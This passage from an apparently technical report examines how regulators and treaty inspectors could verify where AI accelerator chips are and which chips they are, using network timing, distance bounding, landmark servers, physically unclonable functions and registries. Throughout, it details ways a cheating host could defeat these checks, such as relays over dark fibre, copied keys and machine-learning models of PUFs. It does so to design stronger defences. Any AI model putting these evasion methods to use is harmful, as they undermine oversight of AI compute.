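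The host might also get around the formula by using a link faster than ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, which raises the limit from 100 to 150 kilometres per millisecond of delay. An inspector can use the higher figure to guard against this, but legitimate chips will then fail more often. IAPS tested the higher figure on real network data and estimated that more than half of the checks might wrongly fail.

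#### The signing circuit sets the precision

Better networks can reduce only part of the uncertainty, because the inspector also has to know how long the chip takes to sign. Signing requires a lot of arithmetic on a small processor. Suppose it takes between 20 and 23 milliseconds, depending on what else the processor is doing. A genuine chip 100 kilometres away adds 1 millisecond to each answer, so most of its answers will fall within the normal range, even if the inspector stands next to the shell with a perfect clock.

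Repeating the challenge helps with this variation, known as jitter. Over a thousand challenges, an honest chip on site should produce some answers in just over 20 milliseconds, while the relayed chip will never get below 21. Russell Fink, Alan Sherman and colleagues tried a similar approach with TPMs in *Catching the Cuckoo* (2011). By timing the TPM's signatures, they could detect a relay over a fast link with high confidence.

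Repetition doesn't help if the inspector has the wrong minimum signing time. A host that slowed its chips during enrolment could later run them at full speed and use the time saved to hide a relay. The manufacturer or inspector should therefore measure the signing time at the factory, and again after firmware updates. The host might also speed up the signing processor by raising its clock rate. If signing normally takes 20 milliseconds, a clock 10 per cent faster saves about 1.8 milliseconds, enough to hide a relay over 180 kilometres. A designer could prevent this by giving the signing circuit a clock that the host can't adjust.

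#### Separating the timing from the signature

Stefan Brands and David Chaum found a way around the slow signature in 1993. Their method, called distance bounding, times a very simple operation and leaves the signature until afterwards. For an accelerator, it would work like this:

1. The chip chooses a list of secret random bits and sends the inspector's device a hash of the list, so that it can't change them later.
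2. The device sends one random bit and starts its clock. The chip combines this bit with the next one on its secret list and returns the result immediately.
3. They repeat this, say, 20 times.
4. The chip reveals its list and signs a record of the whole exchange. This can take as long as necessary.

A shell doesn't have the secret bits, and if it waits for the genuine chip's reply, it will answer too late. If it guesses, it has a one-in-two chance of being right each time, and about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. It could send guessed challenges to the genuine chip in advance, but the chip would then sign a record containing the wrong bits.

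A simple circuit can combine two bits in nanoseconds, and each nanosecond of uncertainty corresponds to about 10 centimetres of distance. The connections inside a server would add more delay than the circuit. No accelerator on sale is known to support this method, so for chips already in use an inspector has to time signatures instead.

### Location checks for export control

An export regulator can tolerate much more uncertainty than a treaty inspector, because it mainly wants to know which country a chip is in. China's Hainan island is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. If a server in Singapore challenges a chip and the signal spends less than 19 milliseconds travelling, the chip can't be in China, provided the signal went through fibre. A few milliseconds of jitter don't matter at this distance.

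IAPS proposes using a network of trusted servers, called landmarks, to locate chips. Each landmark establishes the chip's maximum distance from it, which defines a circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. With excellent coverage, recent methods have achieved a typical error below 10 kilometres. The chip would probably need only new software. GPS would be more precise, but its signals often don't reach inside data centres, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment.

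IAPS estimates that a landmark network would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The first estimate may assume a much smaller network. Even $12.5 million would buy only a few hundred accelerators. Transformer also reports a successful demonstration on H100s that used Google's existing cloud servers as landmarks.

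#### Misleading the landmarks

The host can delay its answers to enlarge the area where the chip could be. In a 2010 study that IAPS cites, attackers could shift a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74 per cent chance of avoiding detection. IAPS suggests a fixed time limit, after which a regulator would not accept an answer as proof that the chip is outside a restricted country. Delay alone would then not help the host, but honest owners with poor connections would face more questions.

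A host can also reduce delay by renting dark fibre, cable that a network company has laid but isn't using. This is especially useful for a relay. IAPS gives the example of a chip in Kaliningrad, Russia, whose owner says it is in Gdansk, Poland, about 100 kilometres away. If the owner puts a shell in Gdansk and connects it directly to the chip, the relay adds only a little over 1 millisecond. IAPS estimates that such a line would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. That is expensive for a single smuggled chip, but one line could carry the signatures of thousands.

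Attackers can also target the regulator's landmarks. In a 2021 experiment that IAPS describes, an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could move a computer's estimated position by about 700 kilometres. Landmarks close to a suspect site give tighter limits on position but are easier for the host to reach.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia resisted government requirements for such features in 2025. *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (Export Compliance Daily, August 2025) quoted the company as saying there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". Nvidia argued that a built-in way to disable chips would give hackers a route into them. Chinese authorities had also asked whether its chips were secure, and Transformer suggests that Nvidia feared losing foreign customers' trust.

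The security argument is strong against a remote off switch but weak against timing checks. A landmark receives only a signed answer to a random number, which gives it no control over the chip and no access to the owner's data. The commercial argument is harder to dismiss, because customers may prefer chips without any tracking, however it works, and some might turn to Huawei.

Nvidia's position has since changed. It introduced its Fleet Intelligence software in 2025 and now plans to require it of neoclouds outside the United States. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not given a start date, a list of covered chips or the consequences of refusing. According to press reports that Voltgrid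 News cites, the software supports attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs. This would exclude the H100, even though that chip can sign attestation reports. The same press reports put the best accuracy of ping-based checks at about 20 miles (32 kilometres), or roughly a third of a millisecond of delay. At that accuracy, a relay between two data centres in the same metropolitan area could go unnoticed.

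Nvidia will also check chips in person at customers' sites. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) presents these visits as a new measure, while Voltgrid News says Nvidia is continuing an existing practice. The visits could expose shells that a remote check missed, but only if the visitors test the hardware instead of reading labels.

The Chip Security Act, which would require some form of tracking, is close to a vote. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. In July 2026 congressional leaders moved to add it and two other measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the plan (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*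 (Faisal, 2026) says his was the last approval negotiators needed. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill.

The act may not lead to timing checks. According to Faisal, it would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring. Newsroom America says the draft's options are facility inspections, companies' own statements about where chips are, or location signals. Company statements are the weakest of these, since a smuggler's front company would lie. The act would still give regulators a legal basis for asking where chips are, and a false statement could support a prosecution.

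### What a location check places

A timing check establishes a maximum distance to whatever device signed the answer. The result applies to the accelerator only if the key can't be separated from it. A cheap computer with a copied key would answer promptly from the declared site and pass every check, even if the accelerator were elsewhere. IAPS therefore makes the whole scheme conditional on the key staying secret.

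The host might also try to separate the two physically. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the die itself and very difficult to remove. That is reassuring for a single-die accelerator, but in a package with several dies, the designer would have to make sure nobody could detach the signing die from the compute dies.

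Inspectors have several ways to connect the key, the accelerator and the place more firmly.

#### Timing from inside the building

An inspector can put a trusted timing device in the data centre or carry one in. This removes public internet delays, leaving only those of the local connections and the chip. With ordinary signatures, the timing could still be uncertain by a millisecond, enough for a relay over 100 kilometres. A distance-bounding circuit could reduce that distance to the size of the building. The device would need protection from the host between visits, and a copied key would still defeat the check.

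#### Making the accelerator earn the signature

The chip could sign the result of a demanding calculation as well as a random number. A shell would then need access to a real accelerator, but the genuine chip at the secret site could do the calculation, sign the result and send both to the shell. The relay would add only a few milliseconds to a test that lasts many seconds, so no inspector would notice it. A signed calculation therefore helps to show that the key and the accelerator are together, but the inspector still needs a separate timing test to show that they are at the inspected site.

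If the signing circuit signs any result that the server's software gives it, the host can run the calculation on another accelerator and have the registered chip sign the answer. To prevent this, the circuit would have to take results directly from the processors and memory beside it.

Using the chip's memory could make a relay slower. Suppose the inspector loads 80 gigabytes of random data into each of a server's eight GPUs, and each GPU's signing circuit reads the data from memory before it signs. Inside a server, each GPU can receive its 80 gigabytes in about 1.3 seconds. A shell would have to send all 640 gigabytes to the secret site, which would take 51 seconds over a line carrying 100 gigabits a second. The data must be truly random, because otherwise the host could send a short formula for generating them. The circuit must also read the data itself, because if it accepted a hash from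 outside, the shell could compute the hash and send only that.

#### Testing the unit alone

The most direct remedy is to isolate the unit from anything that could answer for it. The inspector removes the accelerator, checks its seal and package, and connects it to trusted equipment in a shielded enclosure with its own power supply. Any answer must then come from inside the enclosure. If the unit also passes a timed calculation, the answers can't be coming from a cheap computer with a copied key.

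| What the host has at the declared site | Ping from a landmark | Distance bounding inside the building | Distance bounding with signed work | Test of the isolated unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shell, with the genuine chip 1,000 km away | Usually fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A shell, with the genuine chip 20 km away | Usually passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A cheap computer with a copied key | Passes | Passes | Passes if it can send the work elsewhere | Fails |

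Shavit's proposal to send sampled chips to a neutral site would let the inspector run this test without bringing much equipment into the host's data centre. The inspector would have to choose the chips and keep them in sight or under seal on the way, since the host could otherwise swap in the genuine ones from the secret site. The test also takes a working accelerator out of service for hours or days, so it suits a random sample better than a whole site.

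## Physically unclonable functions and other fingerprints

A test in a shielded enclosure shows that the accelerator itself is producing the answers. But the inspector still identifies it by a number or key that someone put into the chip, and that someone else may have copied. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit or material that instead derives a fingerprint from accidental differences between chips. Even two dies from the same wafer have transistors of slightly different size and composition, and no factory can reproduce those differences on purpose.

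### The start-up pattern of memory

The easiest PUF to add to a processor uses SRAM, the fast memory that almost every processor contains. An SRAM cell holds one bit in two small circuits joined in a loop, each of which keeps the other in the opposite state. When the power comes on, the cell has no stored value, and slight differences between the circuits' transistors usually determine which value it takes. Most cells therefore start with the same value each time, and the starting values of thousands of cells form a pattern that varies from chip to chip.

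The pattern is never exactly the same twice. In *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025), only about three-quarters of the cells gave the same value in all 300 readings. Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues, in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (2026), measured how temperature affected the patterns of 28 microcontrollers of two related models. They recorded a reference pattern for each chip at 25°C. Later readings at that temperature differed from the reference in about 4 per cent of bits. At 10°C and 50°C, the average difference was between 5 and 8 per cent, depending on the model, and the largest in any reading was 11.4 per cent.

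The change in temperature since enrolment matters more than the temperature itself. An accelerator enrolled in a cool factory may therefore give a noisier pattern if it restarts while still hot.

SRAM also shows its pattern only after losing power completely. An ordinary restart often leaves the old contents in place, so an inspector who wanted a new reading might have to shut the server down. The chip should overwrite the pattern immediately after using it, because any program that could read that memory could copy the fingerprint.

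### One key or many answers

Engineers classify PUFs as "weak" or "strong" by how many challenges they can respond to, not by how secure they are. A weak PUF has very few possible challenges, often just one. For an SRAM PUF, the only challenge is to switch the memory on. The response stays inside the chip, which uses it to make a key.

A strong PUF accepts an enormous number of challenges, and its responses can be read from outside the chip. The best-known design, the arbiter PUF, sends two electrical signals through a series of stages at the same time. Each bit of the challenge sets whether the signals go straight through one stage or cross over. A circuit at the end, the arbiter, outputs one response bit that records which signal arrived first. With 64 stages, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible challenges.

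A registry could use a strong PUF without signatures. At enrolment, the inspector would send the chip, say, 1,000 random challenges and store the responses. At each inspection, they would resend some of those challenges, compare the new responses with the stored ones, and never use those challenges again.

The company Verayo sold a system like this for product packaging. According to the World Economic Forum's *Can computer chip ‘fingerprints’ help fight counterfeiting?*, Canon put Verayo's tags on camera boxes in China, and customers checked them with their phones. A tag passed if at least 96 of 128 response bits matched the database. Verayo had sold more than 40 million chips.

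The database is a weakness for a treaty because anyone who holds the stored answers can impersonate the chip, at least for those challenges. An inspector also could not use the answers to prove anything to a third country that suspected the inspector of inventing the result. A public key has neither problem, so a weak PUF that produces a signing key suits a shared registry better.

### Making a stable key from a noisy pattern

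A key with one wrong bit is useless, and an SRAM pattern can have dozens of wrong bits. The usual remedy is a fuzzy extractor, which works in two stages. The first takes place at enrolment:

1. The chip reads its start-up pattern and chooses a random secret.
2. It encodes the secret with an error-correcting code, which adds enough repetition for the chip to recover the secret if some bits change.
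3. It compares the encoded secret with the pattern bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The result is the helper data.
4. It stores the helper data and erases both the pattern and the secret.

Each time the chip starts up after enrolment, it reads its pattern again and combines it with the helper data. This gives the encoded secret with a few errors, which the error-correcting code fixes. The chip hashes the secret to make a private key and calculates the matching public key, which the registry stored at enrolment. The inspector can then challenge the chip in the same way as one with a fused key.

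In a small example, five memory cells start as 10110 and the secret is a single bit, 1. The code repeats it five times, giving 11111. The helper data, 01001, has a 1 wherever these two strings differ. At the next start the middle cell changes, so the chip reads 10010. It flips the bits marked by the helper data and gets 11011. Four of the five bits are 1, so the chip recovers the correct secret, 1.

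Repeating each bit five times would not be reliable enough in practice. If 8 per cent of cells change at random, a majority of five will be wrong about once in 220 attempts. A chip with a 128-bit secret would then get at least one bit wrong in 44 per cent of its starts. With fifteen cells per bit, the chip would fail about once in 1,200 starts and need 1,920 cells, a tiny amount of memory. Better codes achieve the same reliability with fewer cells, and many designs also leave out cells that proved unstable at enrolment.

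#### What the helper data gives away

The helper data can be public if the pattern is random enough. Someone who sees 01001 in the example knows that the pattern was either 10110, with a secret of 1, or 01001, with a secret of 0. If every cell is equally likely to start as 0 or 1, the two patterns are equally likely and the helper data reveals nothing about the secret. But if 60 per cent of cells start as 1, the first pattern is one and a half times as likely as the second, and someone who guesses that the secret is 1 will be right 60 per cent of the time.

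*Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) reviewed 37 PUF designs that need no special hardware and found that few studies measured how much the helper data revealed. A maker should have to publish that measurement before a registry relies on the maker's keys.

A registry should also keep a copy of the helper data, because a chip that loses it can't reproduce its key. The chip must block repeat enrolment without permission. A second enrolment would generate a new secret and a new key, so one accelerator could obtain two identities.

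### Uniqueness, reliability and false matches

Researchers judge PUFs mainly by two measures, both based on the percentage of bits that differ between two fingerprints. For example, 1011 and 1001 differ in one bit out of four, or 25 per cent.

*Uniqueness* is the average share of bits that differ between fingerprints from different chips. The ideal is 50 per cent, the expected result for two random strings. A higher figure would not be better, because if two chips differed in every bit, anyone who knew one fingerprint would know the other.

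*Reliability* describes how well one chip repeats its own fingerprint. If later readings differ from the first in 4 per cent of bits on average, the reliability is 96 per cent.

Suppose a registry stores a 256-bit fingerprint for each chip and accepts a match if at most 64 bits differ. A genuine chip with 8 per cent noise will differ from its entry in about 20 bits, so it will almost never fail. Two unrelated chips should differ in about 128. If all the bits are independent, the chance that two unrelated chips differ in 64 or fewer is:

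P = [C(256, 0) + C(256, 1) + … + C(256, 64)] / 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶

Here C(256, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* bits differ. A registry of 10 million chips contains about 5 × 10¹³ pairs, so the expected number of false matches is about 0.01. If two entries matched, the inspector could reasonably rule out chance.

This depends heavily on the bits being independent. If the 256 bits of a fingerprint came in identical pairs, different chips would still differ in half of their bits on average, which is the ideal uniqueness of 50 per cent, but only 128 of the bits would carry information.

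| How the 256 bits behave | Chance that two unrelated chips match | Expected false matches among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Like 256 independent bits | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.01 |
| Like 161 independent bits | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2,900 |
| Like 128 independent bits | 6.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 320,000 |

The middle row is a rough estimate based on a real memory chip. *Evaluation of a PUF Device Authentication Scheme on a Discrete 0.13um SRAM* tested a scheme whose designers had relied on a theoretical model of SRAM. Ones and zeros were almost equally common in the chip, but its cells were correlated, and the estimated information content was at most 63 per cent of the ideal. The row applies that percentage to 256, which gives 161.

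A longer fingerprint can make up for correlation, and SRAM has more than enough cells to provide one. But the maker first has to measure the correlation on many chips from different wafers and production lots. A few dozen samples aren't enough to show whether chips from the same position on different wafers tend to have similar fingerprints.

False matches also matter less when an inspector compares a chip with only one entry. Even in the worst row of the table, a randomly chosen substitute would have about one chance in 150 million of passing. However, the table covers only accidental matches, and a host that wants a match will try to produce one deliberately.

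### Predicting a strong PUF's answers

A host can defeat many strong PUFs by learning to predict them. An arbiter PUF with 64 stages has a vast number of challenges, but its behaviour depends on only about 65 numbers, which describe how much each stage delays one signal relative to the other. To a good approximation, the response is:

*r* = sign(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₆₄*x*₆₄ + *w*₆₅)

The *w* values are the chip's hidden delays. Each *x* is +1 or −1, and anyone can calculate it from the challenge. Every response therefore reveals something about the delays, and a standard machine-learning program can estimate them from a modest number of responses.

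In *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010) modeled a single arbiter PUF on a computer worth less than €1,000. They also attacked stronger designs that send one challenge to several arbiter PUFs and combine the results into a single bit.

| 64-stage design | Responses observed | Training time | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arbiter PUF | 640 | 0.01 seconds | 95% |
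| One arbiter PUF | 2,555 | 0.13 seconds | 99% |
| Four combined | 12,000 | 3 minutes 42 seconds | 99% |
| Six combined | 200,000 | 31 hours | 99% |

Rührmair and colleagues used responses from simulated PUFs, but the method still worked when they added errors to imitate real PUFs. A real arbiter PUF repeats only about 95 per cent of its answers when the temperature changes by 45°C, so an inspector who allows for that would also accept a model that is right 95 per cent of the time. Combining more PUFs makes the responses harder to learn but also much noisier, which limits how many a designer can combine.

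A cheating host is well placed to carry out this attack. It owns the chip and can query it freely, and at a million responses a second it would collect 2,555 in less than three milliseconds. The attack doesn't damage the accelerator, so the host can move it to a secret site while a cheap computer runs the model at the declared one.

Designers have responded with more complicated circuits, but attackers have usually broken them eventually. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (Fei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: one design proposed in 2018 was broken in 2020, and another lasted from 2020 to 2024. Even designs that passed standard randomness tests were broken. Fei and colleagues therefore estimate how much the responses already seen reveal about the next one, whatever learning method an attacker uses. *Cross-Layer Roots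 of Trust* (2026) recommends a simpler step, always reporting how many responses an attack needed, because two PUFs can end up equally predictable but take very different amounts of data to learn.

A designer can block the attack by hashing the responses inside the chip, so outsiders never see the raw bits. The chip must then correct errors before hashing. An attacker would have to open the chip and probe the signals between the PUF and the hash circuit, which again risks destroying the accelerator.

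Four years without a successful attack is too short a record for a registry that may have to last for decades. Strong PUFs that reveal their responses are currently a poor choice for accelerator identity.

### Reading and copying a memory PUF

Learning from past answers doesn't work on SRAM, which has only one answer. An attacker has to read it from the chip.

Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) made a physical copy of an SRAM PUF. They used a focused ion beam to alter the circuits of a second chip until its memory started up with a pattern identical to the original's. The target was their own proof-of-concept PUF, not a commercial product. They concluded that SRAM was not well suited to use as a PUF.

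*Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions*, a later review by Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues, describes easier ways to obtain the pattern. Laser imaging of a microcontroller's memory was clear enough to recover the full pattern. That chip had 180-nanometre features, far larger than a modern accelerator's, so the same equipment might not resolve an accelerator's memory cells. An attacker can also probe the circuits that receive the pattern after start-up.

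PUF makers often say that tampering will change the fingerprint and so destroy the key. The review found that people usually assume this and seldom test it. An attacker can remove as much as 99 per cent of a chip's thickness without changing its SRAM pattern. Customers want a PUF that works reliably despite heat, age and voltage changes, but such a PUF will also keep working after careful tampering. Coatings that cover the chip and form part of the PUF are more promising, because an attacker has to damage them to get in.

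*Unclonable* thus describes the physical structure, not the key, and even the structure is not guaranteed to be unclonable. A private key derived from a PUF is an ordinary number. Once someone has read it, any computer can use it, so the host does not need to build a second chip with the same transistors. WireTap and TEE.fail took keys from processors while the keys were in use, and storing those keys in a PUF would not have stopped either attack. A PUF also does not stop a relay, because the genuine chip still produces the answer.

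*Stopping Counterfeits with Physics* (2026), a talk summary from the chip-industry association SEMI, describes a newer idea called "liveness tests". The speaker, Bertrand Cambou of High Entropy Security, proposed them after acknowledging that others can sometimes replicate SRAM PUFs. A real chip's fingerprint varies a little between readings and drifts over the years, and an AI model would check for this variation. The test should catch a device that replays a recorded fingerprint. It is less clear that it would catch a simulator that adds realistic noise, especially one built by a host that has measured the real chip thousands of times.

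### PUFs and fused keys

A PUF's main advantage over a fused key is that the secret does not exist while the chip has no power. An attacker can read blown fuses in a dead chip at leisure, but must keep a PUF at least partly working while attacking it. This would help a registry with broken accelerators whose fused keys a host might extract, because a fault that prevents the PUF's memory from starting also makes its key unrecoverable.

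| | Key in fuses | Key from an SRAM PUF |
|---|---|---|
| Chip without power | The secret is still in the silicon | Only the helper data remains |
| Chip in use | An attack may reveal the key | An attack may reveal the key |
| Ageing | The value should stay fixed | Noise can grow until the key fails |
| Cost | Fuses and equipment to program them | Some memory, error correction and storage for helper data |
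| Trust at enrolment | The factory may have kept a copy of an injected key | The factory need not handle the key, but it built the circuit |

Opinions differ on how much the first row matters. Srini Devadas, who co-founded Verayo, argued that a chip is harder to attack if it must be running during the attack. But *Feasibly clonable functions* (2013) found that ordinary failure-analysis equipment could recover the full response of the most common PUFs, and concluded that they were only marginally more secure than conventional key storage. The second view is probably closer to the truth for a state with such equipment.

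Ageing is a manageable problem. Storing the same value in a cell for years gradually changes its transistors and may shift its preferred start-up value. Overwriting the pattern after use slows this down. If the key fails anyway, an honest host will have a working accelerator that can't be identified by its key, and the inspector will need its fuse identifier or an external fingerprint to confirm which one it is.

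At enrolment, a key derived from a PUF has the same strength and weakness as any other key generated on the chip. The factory need not see the secret, but a dishonest maker could build a circuit that only looks like a PUF and returns a number the maker already knows. Both a real PUF and a fake one would give an outsider plausible helper data and a valid public key.

The two methods can work together. If each Caliptra chip used a PUF to make its own decryption key, instead of sharing one with every chip of its class, an encrypted seed copied from another chip would be useless.

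#### PUFs in current accelerators

Nvidia's H100 appears to rely on fuses, since Gu and colleagues traced its identity key to them. Makers of other AI accelerators publish too little about key storage to show whether any of these chips use a PUF. Some related products do use one. In 2013, Microsemi announced programmable chips with SRAM PUFs, and NXP announced smartcard chips with them. AMD's Versal programmable chips, some of which go into data-centre accelerator cards, have a PUF that protects an encryption key.

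Software might be able to fingerprint accelerators already in use. The designs Li and Merchant reviewed all use ordinary components, and often push them slightly beyond their normal limits until they make errors that differ from chip to chip. One of them, G-PUF, runs a GPU too fast while it multiplies matrices and uses the resulting errors as its response. Responses differed in about 56 per cent of bits between different GPUs and in about 10 per cent when the same GPU repeated the test. However, Li and Merchant say nobody has demonstrated this family of PUFs on unmodified commercial processors.

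Fingerprinting is further developed for DRAM, the ordinary memory in computers. Reading DRAM slightly too quickly produces a pattern usable as a fingerprint in 3 to 90 milliseconds. The memory stacks in an AI accelerator are a type of DRAM, so a similar method might work on them if the maker allowed control over their timing. It would identify the memory stacks but not the compute dies.

Any method run by software has a more basic problem in a registry, because the host controls the software. Li and Merchant warn that an attacker who controls the operating system or driver could record and replay responses, or alter the enrolment data. A software PUF could still help an inspector who has isolated the server and started it with trusted software.

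### Registering chips and chiplets

Two recent designs build enrolment around PUFs. The first, CITADEL, is described in *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* and resembles a small chip registry. It spreads small PUF cells through several of a chip's functional blocks, combines their responses and hashes the result into a 256-bit ChipID. The identity therefore depends on many parts of the die rather than a single area that an attacker could isolate.

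CITADEL is meant to stop a dishonest testing company from seeing a new chip's ID and using it to register a counterfeit. When the chip is first powered up, it sits inside a hardware security module, which connects it to a central database over an encrypted link. If the chip's ID is already in the database, it can't be registered again. The database tracks each registered chip from manufacture to disposal.

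For an accelerator registry, the most useful part is that the system refuses a second registration of the same ID. This would stop a factory from enrolling two devices under one ID, and it would expose an honest mistake at once. But it can't reveal a duplicate that nobody tries to enrol. The ChipID is only a number, so a later inspection would still need proof that the device had produced it from its own silicon. The whole scheme also depends on the security module, which CITADEL's designers compare to a cash machine because they assume an attacker may destroy it but can't corrupt it. Under a treaty, both sides would have to inspect and guard that module.

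CITADEL also marks retired chips in the database and shortens their start-up so that they cannot run. This should hinder recyclers who resell old chips as new. It would do less against a host that falsely reported an accelerator as scrapped, because the central record can change without any change to the chip itself.

CITADEL increased chip area by 10.5 to 17.5 per cent in tests on three small processor designs. The share would be far smaller on an accelerator, because the main unit took up about 0.76 square millimetres in a 45-nanometre process. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the area of an H100 die, although the connections to each protected block would add to this.

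#### InterPUF

The second design is for packages that contain several dies, or chiplets. These often sit on an interposer, a layer of silicon that carries the wiring between them. *InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) proposes putting the PUF in that wiring. Pairs of signals race along neighbouring routes across the interposer, and the results of many races form its fingerprint.

At enrolment, the interposer stores a hash of each chiplet's identity combined with the interposer's own fingerprint. To check a chiplet later, the chiplet and interposer jointly compute whether the hash still matches, without either disclosing its secret. A chiplet moved to another interposer would fail, because the new interposer has a different fingerprint. The full check should take 5 to 30 microseconds per chiplet.

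In a large accelerator, where one die may sign and others compute, this would be evidence that the dies were still in the same package. A registry could then give the whole package one entry with some confidence that nobody had swapped its parts.

The evidence so far comes from simulation. Tashdid and colleagues modelled five chips, whose fingerprints differed from one another in 46 per cent of bits on average, while a single chip reproduced about 98 per cent of its own bits when measured again. Five chips give only ten pairs to compare, far too few to predict false matches among millions of chips. A 2 per cent error rate would also leave about five wrong bits in a 256-bit fingerprint, enough to change the hash, so the design repeats each race and discards those with inconsistent results. Nobody has yet built the design in silicon, and the reconfigurable interposers it is meant for are still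 mostly a research subject.

Tashdid and colleagues also report that a machine-learning attack using logistic regression, a simple method, did no better than guessing after training on 8,000 responses. The design it targeted scrambles its challenges and hides its raw responses. Fei and colleagues point out that one attack may fail on a new PUF only because nobody has yet adapted the attack to it.

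### Fingerprints read from outside

An inspector can also use random features on the outside of an object. The first PUFs were optical. In 2002, researchers at MIT shone a laser through a small block of plastic full of glass beads and recorded the speckled pattern it produced. In 2005, a team led by Russell Cowburn at Imperial College London showed that ordinary surfaces work too. A laser scan could recognise individual sheets of paper, plastic cards and cardboard packets by their microscopic roughness, and it still recognised the paper after the team crumpled and soaked it.

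Arms-control researchers at Sandia National Laboratories developed a reflective particle tag that adds a random pattern to the surface of treaty-limited missiles. The tag is clear plastic containing tiny reflective crystals. An inspector paints it on, lets it harden, and photographs it under lights from several directions. The crystals face random directions, so each light reflects off a different set. To copy the tag, a forger would have to place thousands of crystals at the right positions and angles. Peeling the tag off should disturb the crystals.

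These fingerprints don't depend on a secret, so the registry can let the host see the photographs. Knowing where the crystals are doesn't make it much easier to arrange another set the same way. An external fingerprint also works on a dead accelerator, which would help an official who certifies destroyed chips tell whether one is chip 52 or chip 53.

The tag's position matters as much as it did for Fetter and Garwin's tanks. A tag on the heat sink identifies only the heat sink, and a tag on the package's metal lid, if it has one, is little better because a skilled workshop can move some lids to another package. A tag on the package's base, running up against the edge of the die, would be harder to transfer. If it also extended onto the circuit board, it would show whether someone had moved the package, but every legitimate repair that moved the package would need a new tag and a witness.

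Even a well-placed tag identifies only the package. It doesn't show that the silicon inside works or that nobody has replaced it from below. The inspector can check both by reading the fuse identifiers and running a timed calculation on the same unit.

An inspector also has to be on site with a trusted camera. If the host takes the picture, it can send an old one or photograph the real accelerator at the secret site. Reaching the tag may mean shutting down the server and removing a heat sink, and thermal paste or cleaning could damage the surface. At 15 minutes per accelerator, checking all 10,000 at the declared site would take 2,500 hours of work, while checking a random sample of 30 would take 7.5 hours.

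## Detecting several chips behind one entry

An inspector can use a fingerprint to check whether an accelerator matches its registry entry, but not whether another device is using the same entry elsewhere. Registry operators can detect a duplicate only if both devices answer a challenge or undergo inspection. If only one of them ever does, its record looks like that of a legitimate chip.

### When a hidden chip has to identify itself

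Suppose the host in the running example has left cheap computers with copied keys at the declared site and moved 2,000 accelerators to a secret one. The accelerators can train models without contacting anyone, so the registry receives only the cheap computers' answers. The registry can detect the copying only if something makes the accelerators identify themselves too.

| Occasion | Why the hidden chip would identify itself | How the host could avoid it |
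|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The host has to show the genuine chip | Refuse or delay the visit |
| Repair | The maker checks the entry first | Use its own workshop or scrap the chip |
| Resale | The buyer checks the entry before paying | Keep the chip |
| Licence renewal | The chip stops working without a new licence | Defeat the lock |

The last occasion would arise only if chips needed a new digital licence every month or so. If the licence were just a signed message naming entry 417, the host could install the same message in every chip with that entry's key. The chip should therefore generate a new random number for each renewal and accept only a licence that contains it. Two accelerators with one identity would then need two licences a month, and the registry would issue only one. But a cheap computer needs no licence, so in the running example the hidden accelerator would make the only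 request under its entry, and the host could route that request through the declared site.

Checks at resale work better, because the buyer usually isn't part of the fraud. In *Know Genuineness of Your Mobile Handset*, India's Ministry of Communications tells people to look up a phone's identifying number before buying it, and to avoid the phone if the number is a duplicate or already in use. Roger Johnston, who led the Los Alamos tests of seals, proposed a similar check for products such as medicines. The maker puts a different, unpredictable number on each package, and buyers check it by phone or online. A forger can't guess valid numbers and has to copy them from real packages, so several buyers will eventually check the same number.

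Johnston's method is much better at catching mass copying than single copies. A forger who makes 1,000 fakes from ten real packages puts each number on about 100 fakes. If buyers check one package in ten, the chance that at least two buyers check a given number is more than 99.9 per cent. A host that copies each key once leaves only two devices per entry, and the chance that both are checked is 1 per cent. Over 2,000 entries this would still produce about 20 conflicts, but only if the hidden devices were as likely to be checked as any others.

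### One identity in two places

When both devices contact the registry, the simplest sign of duplication is one entry appearing in two places at once. Responses at different times can also conflict if they come from places too far apart for the chip to have been moved between them in that time. ITU's *Addressing mobile devices with a duplicate unique identifier* (2020), a standard from the UN's telecommunications agency, includes this check for phones, along with limits on how many subscriptions can share one device identifier.

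The registry has to allow for uncertainty about where each answer came from. Suppose timing places one answer within *r*₁ kilometres of a landmark and a later answer within *r*₂ kilometres of another, and the landmarks are *D* kilometres apart. If *t* hours passed between the answers, a single chip must have travelled at a speed of at least:

*v* = (*D* − *r*₁ − *r*₂) / *t*

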